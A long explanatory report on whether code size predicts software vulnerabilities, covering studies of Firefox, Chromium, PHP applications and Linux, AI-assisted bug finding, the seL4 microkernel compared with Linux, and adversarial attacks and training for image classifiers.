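|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, including length | 22–34% | 74–85% | −3% to 7% |
| Churn, developer activity, or all three groups | 17–26% | 49–65% | 16–42% |

The complexity models flagged a third of the files or fewer, but those files held at least three-quarters of the code and about the same proportion of the vulnerabilities, so the models saved almost no reading. The saving implies that the flagged files had between 3 percent fewer and 8 percent more vulnerabilities per line than Firefox as a whole. Vulnerabilities in Firefox therefore grew roughly in proportion to length (an exponent b close to 1). In KOffice, where Koru and colleagues counted ordinary defect fixes, the exponents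 were below 1.

A long file in Firefox was therefore more likely to be vulnerable, but a line in it was about as safe as a line elsewhere. Files flagged by churn and developer activity had 19 to 72 percent more vulnerabilities per line than average. Results were similar for Red Hat's kernel, where using complexity to choose files reduced the lines to inspect by 7 percent, while using churn or developer activity reduced them by over 28 percent.

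### Ordinary bugs in Chromium

Camilo and colleagues studied Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, to see whether a file's ordinary bugs predict future vulnerabilities. They linked 703 vulnerabilities to the files developers had changed to fix them. For each of five releases between 2010 and 2014, they counted the bugs reported in the year before and the vulnerabilities reported in the year after.

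Vulnerable files were longer in every release. The published medians appear to be natural logarithms. If so, the typical vulnerable file had 2 to 2.8 times as many lines as the typical file without a known vulnerability. The team then fitted a model to each release and tested it on the next. The table gives the chance that the model ranked a randomly chosen vulnerable file above a randomly chosen other file. Guessing would score 50 percent.

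| Release tested | Length alone | Length and earlier bugs | Length and earlier security bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 70.9% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| 19 | 66.8% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| 27 | 66.5% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| 35 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 75.3% |

Adding the number of earlier bugs to length did not meaningfully improve the predictions, and it made them worse for release 11. Earlier security bugs clearly helped in the last two releases. Length was also a weak predictor, accounting for only 3 to 8 percent of the variation in which files became vulnerable.

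Camilo and colleagues also compared the 20 files with the most bugs per line and the 20 with the most vulnerabilities per line, and found no file on both lists in any release. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ranking by density favours short files, so chance has a large influence on which files reach the top 20. But the other results are enough to show that a finding about defects may not hold for vulnerabilities.

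### Fourteen web applications

Few vulnerabilities had been reported in the applications Walden and colleagues studied, so they used a scanner, which found about ten times as many. The fourteen applications, which included WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia, were all open source and written in PHP, a language for websites. The team scanned one version from each week between the summers of 2006 and 2008. They checked 298 of the scanner's warnings by hand and found that 54 were false alarms.

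At the start, the density ranged from 0 to 121.4 suspected vulnerabilities per thousand lines. By the end, it ranged from 0.20 to 60.86, a factor of about 300. The applications' lengths varied less, from under 6,000 lines to nearly 400,000, a factor of less than 70. Length alone was therefore a poor predictor of how many vulnerabilities the scanner would report in an application.

Over the two years, the fourteen applications together grew from 872,319 lines to 1,404,178, while the number of suspected vulnerabilities fell from 7,750 to 4,628. A few projects accounted for much of the fall. In SquirrelMail, an email program, a single revision that changed how the program handled all input removed many of them. After one later fix, its count stayed constant, although the program kept growing.

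Walden and colleagues' summary lists code size among the measures that had significant but weak correlations with vulnerability density, 0.31 at best, but their results omit the figures for size. Total complexity, which grows with code length because it sums the complexity of every function, correlated negatively with density. Larger applications may well have had fewer vulnerabilities per line, but dividing by length can produce a negative correlation on its own.

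A measure of security resources did better. It gave a project one point each for publishing security documentation, an address for reporting vulnerabilities, a list of known vulnerabilities, and guidance on secure programming. The score had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the change in density over the two years. With only fourteen projects, however, a few unusual ones can produce a correlation that high.

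Doyle and Walden (2011) repeated the analysis over four years in *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security*, and the relation disappeared. The correlation with the change in density from 2006 to 2010 was 0.21 for the original scores and 0.27 for updated ones, neither significant. They did report a roughly linear relation between the number of lines in a version and its number of suspected vulnerabilities. However, the data points are weekly versions of the same fourteen programs, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

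The new study also used a newer version of the scanner, which recognised 73 kinds of vulnerability in PHP instead of 13. It reported 19,253 suspected vulnerabilities for the middle of 2006, compared with 7,750 from the old version. The higher count and a stricter way of counting lines raised the overall density from 8.88 to 28.12 suspected vulnerabilities per thousand lines, for essentially the same code.

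Removing code can eliminate many suspected vulnerabilities. Between 2009 and 2010, phpMyAdmin, a database management tool, lost about 39,000 lines of code and 5,660 suspected vulnerabilities, or about 145 per thousand lines removed. That is far above the average for the fourteen applications.

### Code from other projects

The code a team writes may be a small part of the program it ships. Most programs reuse libraries, which are ready-made code from other projects, and these often rely on further libraries. Together, these libraries are the program's dependencies. *Software reuse cuts both ways* (Gkortzis, Feitosa and Spinellis, 2021) examined 1,244 open-source Java projects. The median project had 5,210 lines of its own and 96,265 lines from dependencies, so counting only its own code would miss most of the code an attacker could use.

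They scanned both kinds of code and estimated how the number of suspected vulnerabilities depended on four factors at once. Total lines of code had by far the strongest relation. If the other factors were equal, a project one standard deviation above average length had 0.79 standard deviations more suspected vulnerabilities. The figure was 0.12 for the number of dependencies and close to zero for both the number of classes and the share of reused code.

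On its own, the number of dependencies correlated much more strongly with suspected vulnerabilities, at 0.77. Much of that probably reflects length, because each dependency adds lines of code. The number of dependencies also correlated with the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, at 0.62. Of the 11,328 dependencies, 24.9 percent had at least one publicly disclosed vulnerability, and these dependencies affected 65 percent of the projects.

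Based on the totals, the projects' own code had about 3.1 suspected vulnerabilities per thousand lines and reused code had about 2.5, though the second figure counts popular libraries several times. A team that replaces its own code with a library of the same length would therefore see little or no increase in suspected vulnerabilities on average. But libraries often contain far more code than the team needs, and the extra code adds vulnerabilities.

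The correlation with size is much stronger here than in Vista, partly because Gkortzis and colleagues compared whole projects, most of which had hundreds of warnings. Scanner warnings are less reliable than a record of confirmed flaws. When the team checked thirteen warnings by hand, six were correct, three were false and four remained undecided. Longer code also produces more false alarms, which may strengthen the correlation.

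### Change, popularity, age and language

Recent change is the strongest alternative to size as a predictor of vulnerability in these studies. In Firefox, the number of changes to a file met Shin and colleagues' standard for a useful predictor in all 80 of their tests. Longer files are changed more often, but the savings in lines take length into account, and churn still did better than complexity by that measure. In the PHP applications, however, Walden and colleagues found no significant relation between churn and vulnerability density. They suggest this may be because they compared weekly versions, most of which differ very little.

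The number of developers who changed a file is harder to separate from the file's length. In Red Hat's kernel, it was the only single measure that met Shin and colleagues' standard in more than half of the tests. Zimmermann and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same kernel in which files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. As they report it, the figure is not adjusted for length, and a file that nine people have changed is probably long. *Large-scale empirical study of important features indicative of discovered vulnerabilities* (Zhang, De Carne De Carnavalet and colleagues, 2019) compared 780 applications with a total of 6,498 vulnerabilities and found that human factors, as well as complexity, help to explain the number discovered.

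Evidence on popularity is mixed. The more popular PHP applications had more public vulnerability reports, but Gkortzis and colleagues found no significant relation between how many projects used a dependency and how many disclosed vulnerabilities it had. Their test was weak because half of the dependencies appeared in only one project. Popularity could also increase reports at first, because more people find flaws, and reduce them later, because fewer flaws remain.

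People have had more time to find and fix flaws in old code. Walden and colleagues cite a study that found vulnerability reports slowly becoming rarer in the oldest code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. The median vulnerability there had lasted 2.6 years. Such estimates are probably too low because they leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

The gap between Rust and C++ in Android suggests that language matters, but scanners are a poor way to compare languages. Walden and colleagues quote reports by two scanner companies that give average densities of 0.30 per thousand lines for programs in C and C++ and 17.72 for programs in Java, which would make Java code almost 60 times as vulnerable. But the companies used different scanners on different kinds of program, and a new version of one scanner more than doubled the count for the PHP applications.

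### A new way of counting in Linux

Public totals can also change when an organisation adopts a new rule for counting. In early 2024 the Linux kernel developers took over issuing CVEs for the kernel, which other groups had until then done haphazardly. Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, wrote in *Linux CVEs, more than you ever wanted to know* (2025) that the developers went from issuing none to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025.

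The developers' policy, quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Kernel Project Becomes CVE Numbering Authority*, explains much of the rise. Almost any kernel bug might let an attacker compromise the system, but this is often not obvious when the bug is fixed. The policy is therefore to assign CVEs very liberally, to any bug fix the team identifies. Under the Linux kernel documentation, a CVE that any other group assigns to a supported version of the kernel is invalid, so the public total depends on this one team's judgement.

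Meissner (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, reports more than 4,500 kernel CVEs for 2024 and 2025. Even if that is the total for both years, it averages about 2,250 a year, compared with about 75 a year for Red Hat's kernel in the period that Shin and colleagues studied. The kernel has grown since then, but a thirtyfold increase in the CVE count does not mean it has become thirty times as vulnerable.

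Meissner, who works for the Linux distributor SUSE, was writing after the team had published 432 CVEs in less than two days in July 2026. In the same discussion, Peter Gutmann complained that these might contain a single security problem among hundreds of trivial fixes. He was deliberately exaggerating, but nobody can tell how many of the 432 matter without examining each one.

Mozilla grouped 316 internally found security bugs under three CVEs for Firefox 150, released in April 2026. The Linux kernel team might have issued hundreds of CVEs for the same fixes. Comparing the two programs by CVE count would therefore measure how their developers assign CVEs more than the size or quality of the code.

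### Searches with AI

Throughout 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that it fixed 423 in April 2026. AI models had found most of the bugs fixed that month. The counting rule does not explain the increase, because the April figure counts individual bugs, not CVEs. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 bugs in an earlier release, and that the stronger Claude Mythos Preview then found 271.

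Firefox had not grown much in those months, so the increase came almost entirely from better searching. SecurityWeek quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs. They had survived because nobody had spent enough time on the right code. SecurityWeek inferred from the small number of CVEs that many of the 271 bugs were probably minor, but Mozilla later reported that it had rated 180 of them high severity.

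Linux had a similar rise. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) reports about 500 CVEs for version 6.9, about 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. The team used its new policy throughout this period. According to a comment reposted as *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day, and most of them are now correct.

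These figures count vulnerabilities by the release that fixed them, so they do not show that recent releases are worse. In an exchange with bagder, Kroah-Hartman described the work as fixing "lots of old debt" and said developers were not adding more buggy code. Mozilla's published examples include bugs that were 15 and 20 years old, so age had evidently not made that code safe, even though researchers had examined the browser intensively.

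It is less clear whether the number of new finds increases with code size. Mozilla assigned each automated search a file, chosen using human judgement and automatic signals, so a count of finds per file would partly reflect where Mozilla expected the risk to be. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) quotes a report that the finds in Linux are mostly of lower priority and often in old or obscure drivers. This suggests that AI is reaching neglected code as well as the code most exposed to attack. But drivers make up a large part of the kernel, so a search that treated every line equally would also find many flaws there.

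One participant in the exchange with bagder pointed out that the kernel has about 200 times as much code as curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but not 200 times as many CVEs. The kernel team's liberal CVE policy should have raised its total, so a difference in counting probably does not explain the shortfall. A difference in exposure might explain it, since curl handles data straight from the internet, while much of the kernel consists of drivers for devices that a given computer does not have.

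## Linux compared with a microkernel design

A driver for an obscure device matters to the security of Linux because, once loaded, it has as much control over the machine as the rest of the kernel. A microkernel design takes that control away without making the driver any shorter. Comparing the two designs therefore helps distinguish the risk due to the amount of code from the risk due to the control each piece of code has.

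### Reading a file

A processor runs code in one of two modes. In kernel mode, code can use all of the memory and every device. In user mode, where applications run, it can use only what the kernel allows, so an application that wants to read a file has to ask for help. In Linux this takes four steps:

1. The application executes a system-call instruction, which switches the processor to kernel mode and starts the kernel's system-call handler.
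2. The handler calls the file system code, which works out where on the disk the data is.
3. The file system calls the disk driver, which tells the disk to fetch the data.
4. The kernel copies the data into the application's memory and switches the processor back to user mode.

Everything between the first step and the last runs in kernel mode as parts of one program. In a microkernel system, the file system and the driver are separate processes in user mode, called servers, which communicate through messages:

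1. The application sends a message to the file server. The microkernel delivers it and lets the file server run.
2. The file server works out where the data is and sends a message to the disk driver, again through the microkernel.
3. The driver tells the disk to fetch the data and replies to the file server.
4. The file server replies to the application.

The messages take extra work. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) counts two mode switches for a Linux system call, and four mode switches and two context switches for a call to a server. In a context switch, the processor changes from one process's memory to another's. The read described above needs at least eight mode switches and four context switches, because the file server also has to call the driver.

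If an attacker takes over a Linux driver by feeding it malformed data, the attacker's code runs in kernel mode, where it can read the memory of every process and change any file. In the microkernel system, the same attack gives control of one process, which can use its own device and exchange messages with a few other processes. The possible damage then depends on the driver. A hijacked disk driver can still corrupt or withhold the files on the disk, but a hijacked USB driver cannot harm an application that does not use USB.

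Part of this protection has to come from hardware. Many devices can write to memory directly, so a hijacked driver could use its device to overwrite the kernel. Heiser's *seL4* (2026) describes systems that prevent this with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach.

### An estimate from size alone

Biggs and colleagues put Linux at about 26 million lines of code and seL4 at about 9,000. For Linux they assumed 0.5 defects per thousand lines, the lowest of the published densities they cite, which gives about 13,000 defects. The same density would give seL4 about 5.

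The ratio between the two results, about 2,900 to 1, is the ratio between the two sizes, because the calculation assumes that a line in a microkernel is as likely to contain a bug as a line in Linux. The early history of seL4 suggests otherwise. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built the kernel, reports 160 bugs in its C code. Testers and students found 16 of them before verification of the code had started in earnest, and the other 144 were found later. In a kernel of about 8,700 lines, 144 bugs is almost 17 per thousand lines, more than thirty times the assumed figure.

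That density comes from a young program. Its debugging and testing had taken only two months, according to 2009 slides from NICTA, the Australian research organisation where the team then worked, whereas Linux has had decades of use. But no plausible difference in density would cancel the difference in size. Even if a microkernel had 17 defects per thousand lines and Linux only 0.5, the Linux kernel would have 13,000 defects and the microkernel about 150.

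It has also grown. Kernels of the L4 family, to which seL4 belongs, went from 6,000 to 9,000 lines in twenty years, and Heiser now gives 10,000 to 12,000 for seL4. Linux had reached 40 million lines by October 2025, according to Heiser (2025), in *Why Change the Kernel When You Have seL4?*

### 115 critical vulnerabilities

To get better evidence than an estimate, Biggs and colleagues assessed how each of the 115 Linux CVEs rated critical as of late 2017 would have affected a system built on seL4. The ratings run from 0 to 10, with 9.0 or more counted as critical, and depend mainly on how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much harm it does.

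No seL4-based system with all of Linux's functions existed, so the team imagined one, divided into isolated servers that each had only the privileges they needed. They imagined it running a bug-free, security-critical application that needed networking, file storage and a display. For each flaw, they asked whether an attacker could use it to read the application's data (a loss of confidentiality), alter the data (a loss of integrity) or stop the application from working (a loss of availability). Where a CVE listed arbitrary code execution as a possibility, they assumed that an attacker could achieve it.

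Two of the three authors rated each CVE independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three CVEs had too little information to classify, leaving 112.

| Effect of the seL4-based design | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation eliminates the threat to the application | 33 | 29% |
| Formal verification of the kernel eliminates it | 12 | 11% |
| The application loses a service but no data | 19 | 17% |
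| The attacker can still harm confidentiality or integrity | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

Biggs and colleagues conclude that a system built on a verified microkernel would have eliminated 40 percent of the vulnerabilities and left only 4 percent critical. They reasoned that the 43 CVEs that could still harm confidentiality or integrity would no longer be critical because the attacker would not control the whole system, but they did not calculate new scores for them.

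Isolation eliminates, for example, CVE-2015-4001, a flaw in a driver for USB devices connected over Wi-Fi. The driver could get a negative number from a subtraction and then treat it as a very large amount of data to copy. An attacker could send a crafted packet to overwrite memory, crash the kernel and perhaps run code with full control of the machine. In the imagined system, the attacker would control only the driver's process, which the application does not use.

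Isolation alone would not prevent flaws like CVE-2014-9803. The kernel on some Nexus devices mishandled memory pages that programs should be able to execute but not read, and a malicious application could use the mistake to gain kernel privileges. Every kernel must manage memory pages, so a microkernel could contain the same mistake. The raters counted this flaw as eliminated because the proof for seL4 rules it out.

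CVE-2015-8961 is a flaw in ext4, a Linux file system. In Linux, it could expose every file or crash the kernel. If the file system ran as a server, an attacker could still crash that server, but the kernel would keep running, and files that an application had encrypted with its own key would stay secret. Biggs and colleagues therefore describe the result as a loss of availability alone. However, their full list of ratings records the same CVE as a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and their totals are based on that list. Correcting the entry would change the counts of 19 and 43 to 20 and 42.

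CVE-2016-7912, a USB flaw like the first example, is among the 43 that could still harm confidentiality or integrity. A reader of microkerneldude's *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), a post on Heiser's blog, asked why it was rated worse than the first example when the application does not need USB. Heiser answered that the details were hard to reconstruct after more than five years.

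According to the same post, most of the 43 are attacks that take control of the graphics processor. The attacker could then alter the display and trick a user into typing sensitive information. The individual ratings fit this description, since 27 of the 43 are for losses of integrity and availability without a direct loss of confidentiality.

The microkernel would not have helped against CVE-2017-0563, a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needs access to an internal connection through which an attacker could also replace the phone's firmware or the program that starts the kernel, because the phone did not require a valid signature on either. The attacker's code would then run before seL4, so no proof about seL4 would apply.

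### Isolation and size

Isolation accounts for most of the benefit. In 95 of the 112 cases (85 percent), the microkernel design eliminates or limits the harm by moving the flawed code into a separate process. The code is no shorter and still contains the mistake. Only the 12 cases that required verification depend on the kernel itself being correct, and for those Biggs and colleagues rely on the proof instead of assuming that a small kernel would have avoided the mistake.

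The results are therefore good evidence for giving each part of a system few privileges, but they show little about the effect of total size. A microkernel system with all of Linux's functions would still need drivers, file systems and networking code, plus code to pass messages between them. It could easily be longer than Linux and still be safer. Kernel size matters in this comparison because every application has to trust the kernel, whereas it has to trust only the servers it uses.

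The method also favours the microkernel. Every flaw in the sample came from Linux, so the imagined system could only do as well as Linux or better. The sample could not include flaws that exist only in microkernel systems. Such flaws do exist, and Heiser's 2026 article acknowledges critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernel systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. When a reader of the blog post asked whether the design might create new ways to attack a system, Heiser did not see how it could, but accepted that engineers might find it harder than expected to keep a real system strictly modular.

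The authors discuss six possible problems and rate how much each threatens their conclusions.

| Possible problem | Their reply | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Linux may not represent other monolithic systems | Windows and macOS have similar functions in their kernels | Very low |
| Scores favour remote attacks, so the sample may contain too many network flaws | The application needs the network, so this would understate the benefit | Low |
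| Critical flaws may differ from other serious flaws | There is no reason to suspect a radical difference, and critical flaws matter most | Low |
| Engineers may be unable to isolate services properly | Minix and QNX show that they can | Low to medium |
| Applications may trust system services too much | The aim was to find out how much security is achievable | Low |
| Many applications do not need a trustworthy display | This would understate the benefit | Low |

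The reply about the display is persuasive. If more than half of the 43 weaker cases involve the graphics processor, an application without a display would avoid at least another 22 attacks, and the share eliminated would rise from 40 to about 60 percent. The reply about applications that trust too much is less convincing because it answers a different question. Biggs and colleagues admit that they assumed a best case that most current applications would not meet. Existing software moved to such a system would probably gain less protection than the totals suggest, as the ext4 example shows.

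Two problems are not among the six. All three authors worked on the case for seL4, whose development Heiser had led for years, and they knew which design each rating would favour. They do not report how often the two raters disagreed. The sample is also uneven. Of the 115 CVEs, 74 have identifiers from 2016 or 2017, and 12 of the 43 weaker cases have almost consecutive numbers and identical ratings, which suggests that somebody reported a batch of flaws in one component. Biggs and colleagues give a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points, which is about right for 112 independent cases but too small if many came in batches.

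How much isolation can help also depends on where the defects in Linux are. Heiser's lecture *Verification and seL4* (2023) cites an automatic analysis of Linux source code by Chou and colleagues (2001), which found a high density of bugs, especially in device drivers. Palix and colleagues (2011) repeated the analysis. If drivers have more defects per line than other code, moving them out of the kernel removes a larger share of its defects than of its code. However, Chou's result describes the Linux of 2001, and most of today's drivers are newer.

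Comparing parts of one kernel separates the effect of size from that of location. In Linux, a thousand lines of driver code run with the same privileges as a thousand lines of scheduling code. A higher density of flaws in the drivers must therefore have some other cause, such as the difficulty of the hardware or the smaller number of people who can test each device.

### How a small kernel made a proof possible

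The seL4 team kept the kernel small by leaving out everything that could run in user mode, including the policy for allocating memory. At startup the kernel gives all free memory to the first user process, which has to supply some of it whenever the kernel needs more.

The core proof shows that the C code meets a formal specification. Further proofs cover the kernel's ability to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a separate tool checks that the compiled program matches the C code.

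| Work on the original seL4 | Effort |
|---|---|
| Design, as a working model in another language | 2 person-years |
| First version in C | 2 weeks |
| Debugging and testing | 2 months |
| Proof of the kernel | 12 person-years |
| Reusable methods and tools for proofs | 10 person-years |
| Total, rounded | 25 person-years |

These figures are from the NICTA slides. Heiser's 2026 article gives 11 person-years for the proof itself, and Trustworthy Systems estimates that repeating the whole project would take less than 10 person-years. The group compares this with a demanding conventional security certification, which costs $1,000 per line by an industry rule of thumb. Certifying seL4 that way would have cost about $8.7 million and provided less assurance than the proof.

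The team restricted more than the kernel's size. They wrote it in a restricted form of C without several features that make programs hard to reason about, and they limited the points at which one activity could interrupt another. The verified kernel also runs on a single processor core. A 9,000-line kernel without these restrictions might have been much harder to prove correct, so the project is evidence for the simplicity that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended as well as for small size.

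Heiser wrote in the 2018 post that nobody could verify Linux in the same way because verification effort grows with the square of code size. Linux was about 2,900 times as long as seL4. Squaring that ratio and multiplying by seL4's 12 person-years gives about 100 million person-years. If effort grew only in proportion to size, Linux would take about 35,000 person-years.

The larger number is not a reliable estimate. The square law that Matichuk and colleagues found applies to formal statements, not lines of code, and Heiser's 2026 article refers to the size of the specification instead. The estimate also extrapolates a long way, from thousands of lines to tens of millions. But even the smaller number, 35,000 person-years, is far more than any verification project has received, so Heiser's practical conclusion for 2018 did not depend on the square law.

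AI may have changed how much work verification takes. In October 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a new checker for Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the checker and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by one expert. Lean's developers call such a checker a kernel, but it does not control hardware or run other programs, so an operating system kernel is harder to verify. Even so, the result makes person-year figures from 2009 a poor guide to how much work a small verified program takes now.

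Proofs also need work whenever the kernel changes. In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed a correctness proof for a version of seL4 designed for real-time systems such as cars. This version makes wide-ranging changes to the kernel. Its proof took years and so far covers only RISC-V processors. In August the company finished the proof that seL4 protects confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors.

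### Flaws reported in seL4

The proofs cover only some of seL4's configurations, which vary by processor and build options. Even in a verified configuration, the proofs assume that the hardware, the startup code and a small amount of low-level code work correctly. The release notes from seL4 (2024), seL4 (2025) and seL4 (2026) list seven security flaws.

| Release | Flaw | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
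| 13.0.0, July 2024 | Two ways to crash the kernel | Unverified configurations |
| 13.0.0, July 2024 | Old contents of cleared memory could remain visible | An area outside the proofs, on some Arm processors |
| 14.0.0, November 2025 | A way to crash the kernel | Unverified configurations that run virtual machines on x86 processors |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | A way to crash the kernel | 32-bit Arm configurations, some of them verified, in a step the proofs assume to be correct |
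| 16.0.0, July 2026 | A way to run an attacker's code in kernel mode | Unverified configurations that run virtual machines on x86 processors |
| 16.0.0, July 2026 | One program could interfere with a processor register belonging to another | Arm configurations, some of them verified, in a step the proofs assume to be correct |

None of the seven was a mistake in code that the proofs cover. But two of them affected verified configurations, and one of those could bring down the whole system, so a user who had heard only that seL4 was proved correct might have expected better. In 2018 the developers also had to add protection against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws (seL4, 2018). No proof about the kernel's C code could have made that protection unnecessary.

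The seven security flaws alone outnumber the five defects of all kinds predicted from seL4's size. The comparison is rough because the unverified configurations contain code not counted in the 9,000 lines, but it shows that small size alone did not keep seL4 free of serious flaws. One crash remained possible in every release from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, even though the kernel is short enough for one person to read.

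According to the 2026 notes, work on the proofs for the real-time version also exposed a number of the problems fixed in that release. For 17.0.0, a later release, the developers also audited the parts of verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 project thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the problems fixed in 17.0.0.

### Speed and use since 2018

Microkernels were popular in the 1980s but slow, and IBM lost about $2 billion on a microkernel system called Workplace OS. Some researchers concluded that every microkernel would be slow. The L4 kernel of 1993 changed this by making message passing much faster.

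The time a message takes still varies greatly between microkernels. Heiser's 2025 talk compares the time for a message and its reply on the same Intel processor.

| Microkernel | Processor cycles for a message and reply |
|---|---|
| Minimum the hardware requires | 790 |
| seL4 | 986 |
| Fiasco.OC | 2,717 |
| Google's Zircon | 8,157 |

For a busy server that makes 61,000 system calls a second, Heiser assumed two such exchanges per call at about 1,000 cycles each. This comes to 122 million cycles a second, or about 4 percent of a 3 GHz processor core. With Zircon's figure, the exchanges would take about a third of a core, so the overhead of isolation depends heavily on the microkernel.

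Networking is a harder test, because each packet may pass through several processes. LionsOS, a system that Heiser's group built on seL4, makes 15 context switches to receive a lone packet and send it back out, compared with 2 in Linux. Heiser estimated the extra work at about 6,000 cycles per packet. A one-gigabit-per-second connection carries about 83,000 full-sized packets a second, so the extra work would take about 17 percent of a 3 GHz core.

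Under load, packets arrive close together, and each process handles several before passing control to the next. Heiser measured 5 to 10 packets for each signal from the network card. On a single core of a small Arm computer, Linux needed 1.8 to 3.5 times as many cycles per byte as LionsOS, depending on the load.

Heiser attributes this to the amount of code that runs. The shared part of LionsOS's networking has fewer than 1,000 lines, compared with about a million for all of Linux's networking. For one Ethernet controller, the LionsOS driver has 569 lines and the Linux driver has 4,775. But much of the difference is because LionsOS does less. It is for devices with a fixed purpose, such as a payment terminal, and its designers decide in advance which parts may communicate. Linux has to support almost any combination of programs and hardware, so the measurements do not show that a microkernel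 system with all of Linux's functions would be faster than Linux.

Most LionsOS components have fewer than 500 lines, and early experiments suggest that they are small enough for automatic tools to verify. Engineers can check each component separately because seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. This would extend the benefits of proof beyond the kernel without requiring a single proof of the whole system.

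QNX has long been used routinely in safety-critical systems. Civilian products that use seL4 include electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO, starting with a model launched in 2024. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited participants to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded.

Heiser (2026) acknowledges that seL4 is hard to use, calling it "the assembly language of OSes" because developers must supply every driver and service themselves. Heiser adds that most successful projects had help from seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university. As of October 2025, the creators' own general-purpose system was still at an early stage. A separate project, Genode, already offers one called Sculpt OS. Genode's August 2026 release included faster performance on PCs with its own microkernel and an environment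 for running drivers from Linux 6.18 (Holwerda, 2026, *Genode OS Framework 26.08 released*).

LionsOS can also reuse Linux drivers, usually by running each one with a copy of Linux in its own virtual machine. This saves developers from rewriting thousands of lines for every device, but an application that depends on the driver then also relies on a large amount of Linux code. Heiser therefore advises against reusing Linux drivers for safety-critical devices.

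## Network size and robustness in image classifiers

Researchers study the effect of size in image classifiers by attacking whole networks, because a classifier has no driver that engineers could move into a separate process.

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, deer and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a classifier's input is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The classifier scores every class and outputs the one with the highest score. In the standard test, an attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, a change people seldom notice.

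### Why small changes flip an answer

The attacker can choose the direction of each of the 3,072 changes. Suppose raising any one number by 1 moves the gap between the horse score and the deer score by 0.0005, upwards for some numbers and downwards for others. Random changes of 8 would mostly cancel and typically move the gap by about 0.2. If the attacker picks the harmful direction every time, the effects add up to 3,072 × 8 × 0.0005, or about 12. Real networks are more complicated than this, but many behave similarly enough under such small changes for the attack to work.

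An attacker who has the network's parameters can find the harmful directions by calculating the gradient, which measures how quickly the network's error would rise if each number in the image increased slightly. The fast gradient sign method then moves every number by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction raises the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any number that has passed the limit.

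Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that classified handwritten digits with 99.2 percent accuracy. The one-step attack cut this to 6.4 percent. It could change each pixel by up to 30 percent of the range from black to white, a looser limit than for CIFAR-10.

### Training against the worst change

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the one-step attack to make pictures for adversarial training, and the error rate on attacked pictures fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended the method to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where it again protected against one-step attacks.

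Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula:

min_θ 𝔼[ max_{δ∈S} loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change to the picture, chosen from the set S of allowed changes. The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and 𝔼 is the average over pictures. The attacker searches for the worst change to each picture (the inner max), while the developer searches for parameters that keep the average loss low despite those changes (the outer min). In practice, each round of training runs PGD on a batch of pictures to find changes that make the loss as high as possible, then updates the parameters as usual on the changed pictures.

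Adversarial training with ten attack steps per picture takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Its inner search, PGD, is approximate and could miss the worst change to a picture. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and kept reaching nearly the same loss. This suggests, but does not prove, that attacks of the same kind will not do much better.

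Training greatly affected the digit classifier's robustness at a fixed size. Under the one-step attack, the network was 6.4 percent accurate after ordinary training, while one with the same layers was 95.6 percent accurate after adversarial training with PGD.

### Networks too small to learn

Mądry and colleagues also varied network size, starting with a digit classifier that, judging by its layers, had about 13,000 parameters, and repeatedly doubling the width of the layers. Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every picture, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks learned to classify attacked digits.

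In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read the published chart as showing that accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten digits, to roughly 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters. Accuracy then rose to about 95 percent at 3 million.

Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. Ordinary training only has to find a boundary that separates pictures of different classes. Adversarial training also has to keep the boundary out of a small box around every picture, because the attacker can move the picture anywhere in that box. Avoiding the boxes requires a more complicated boundary, which a small network may be unable to represent.

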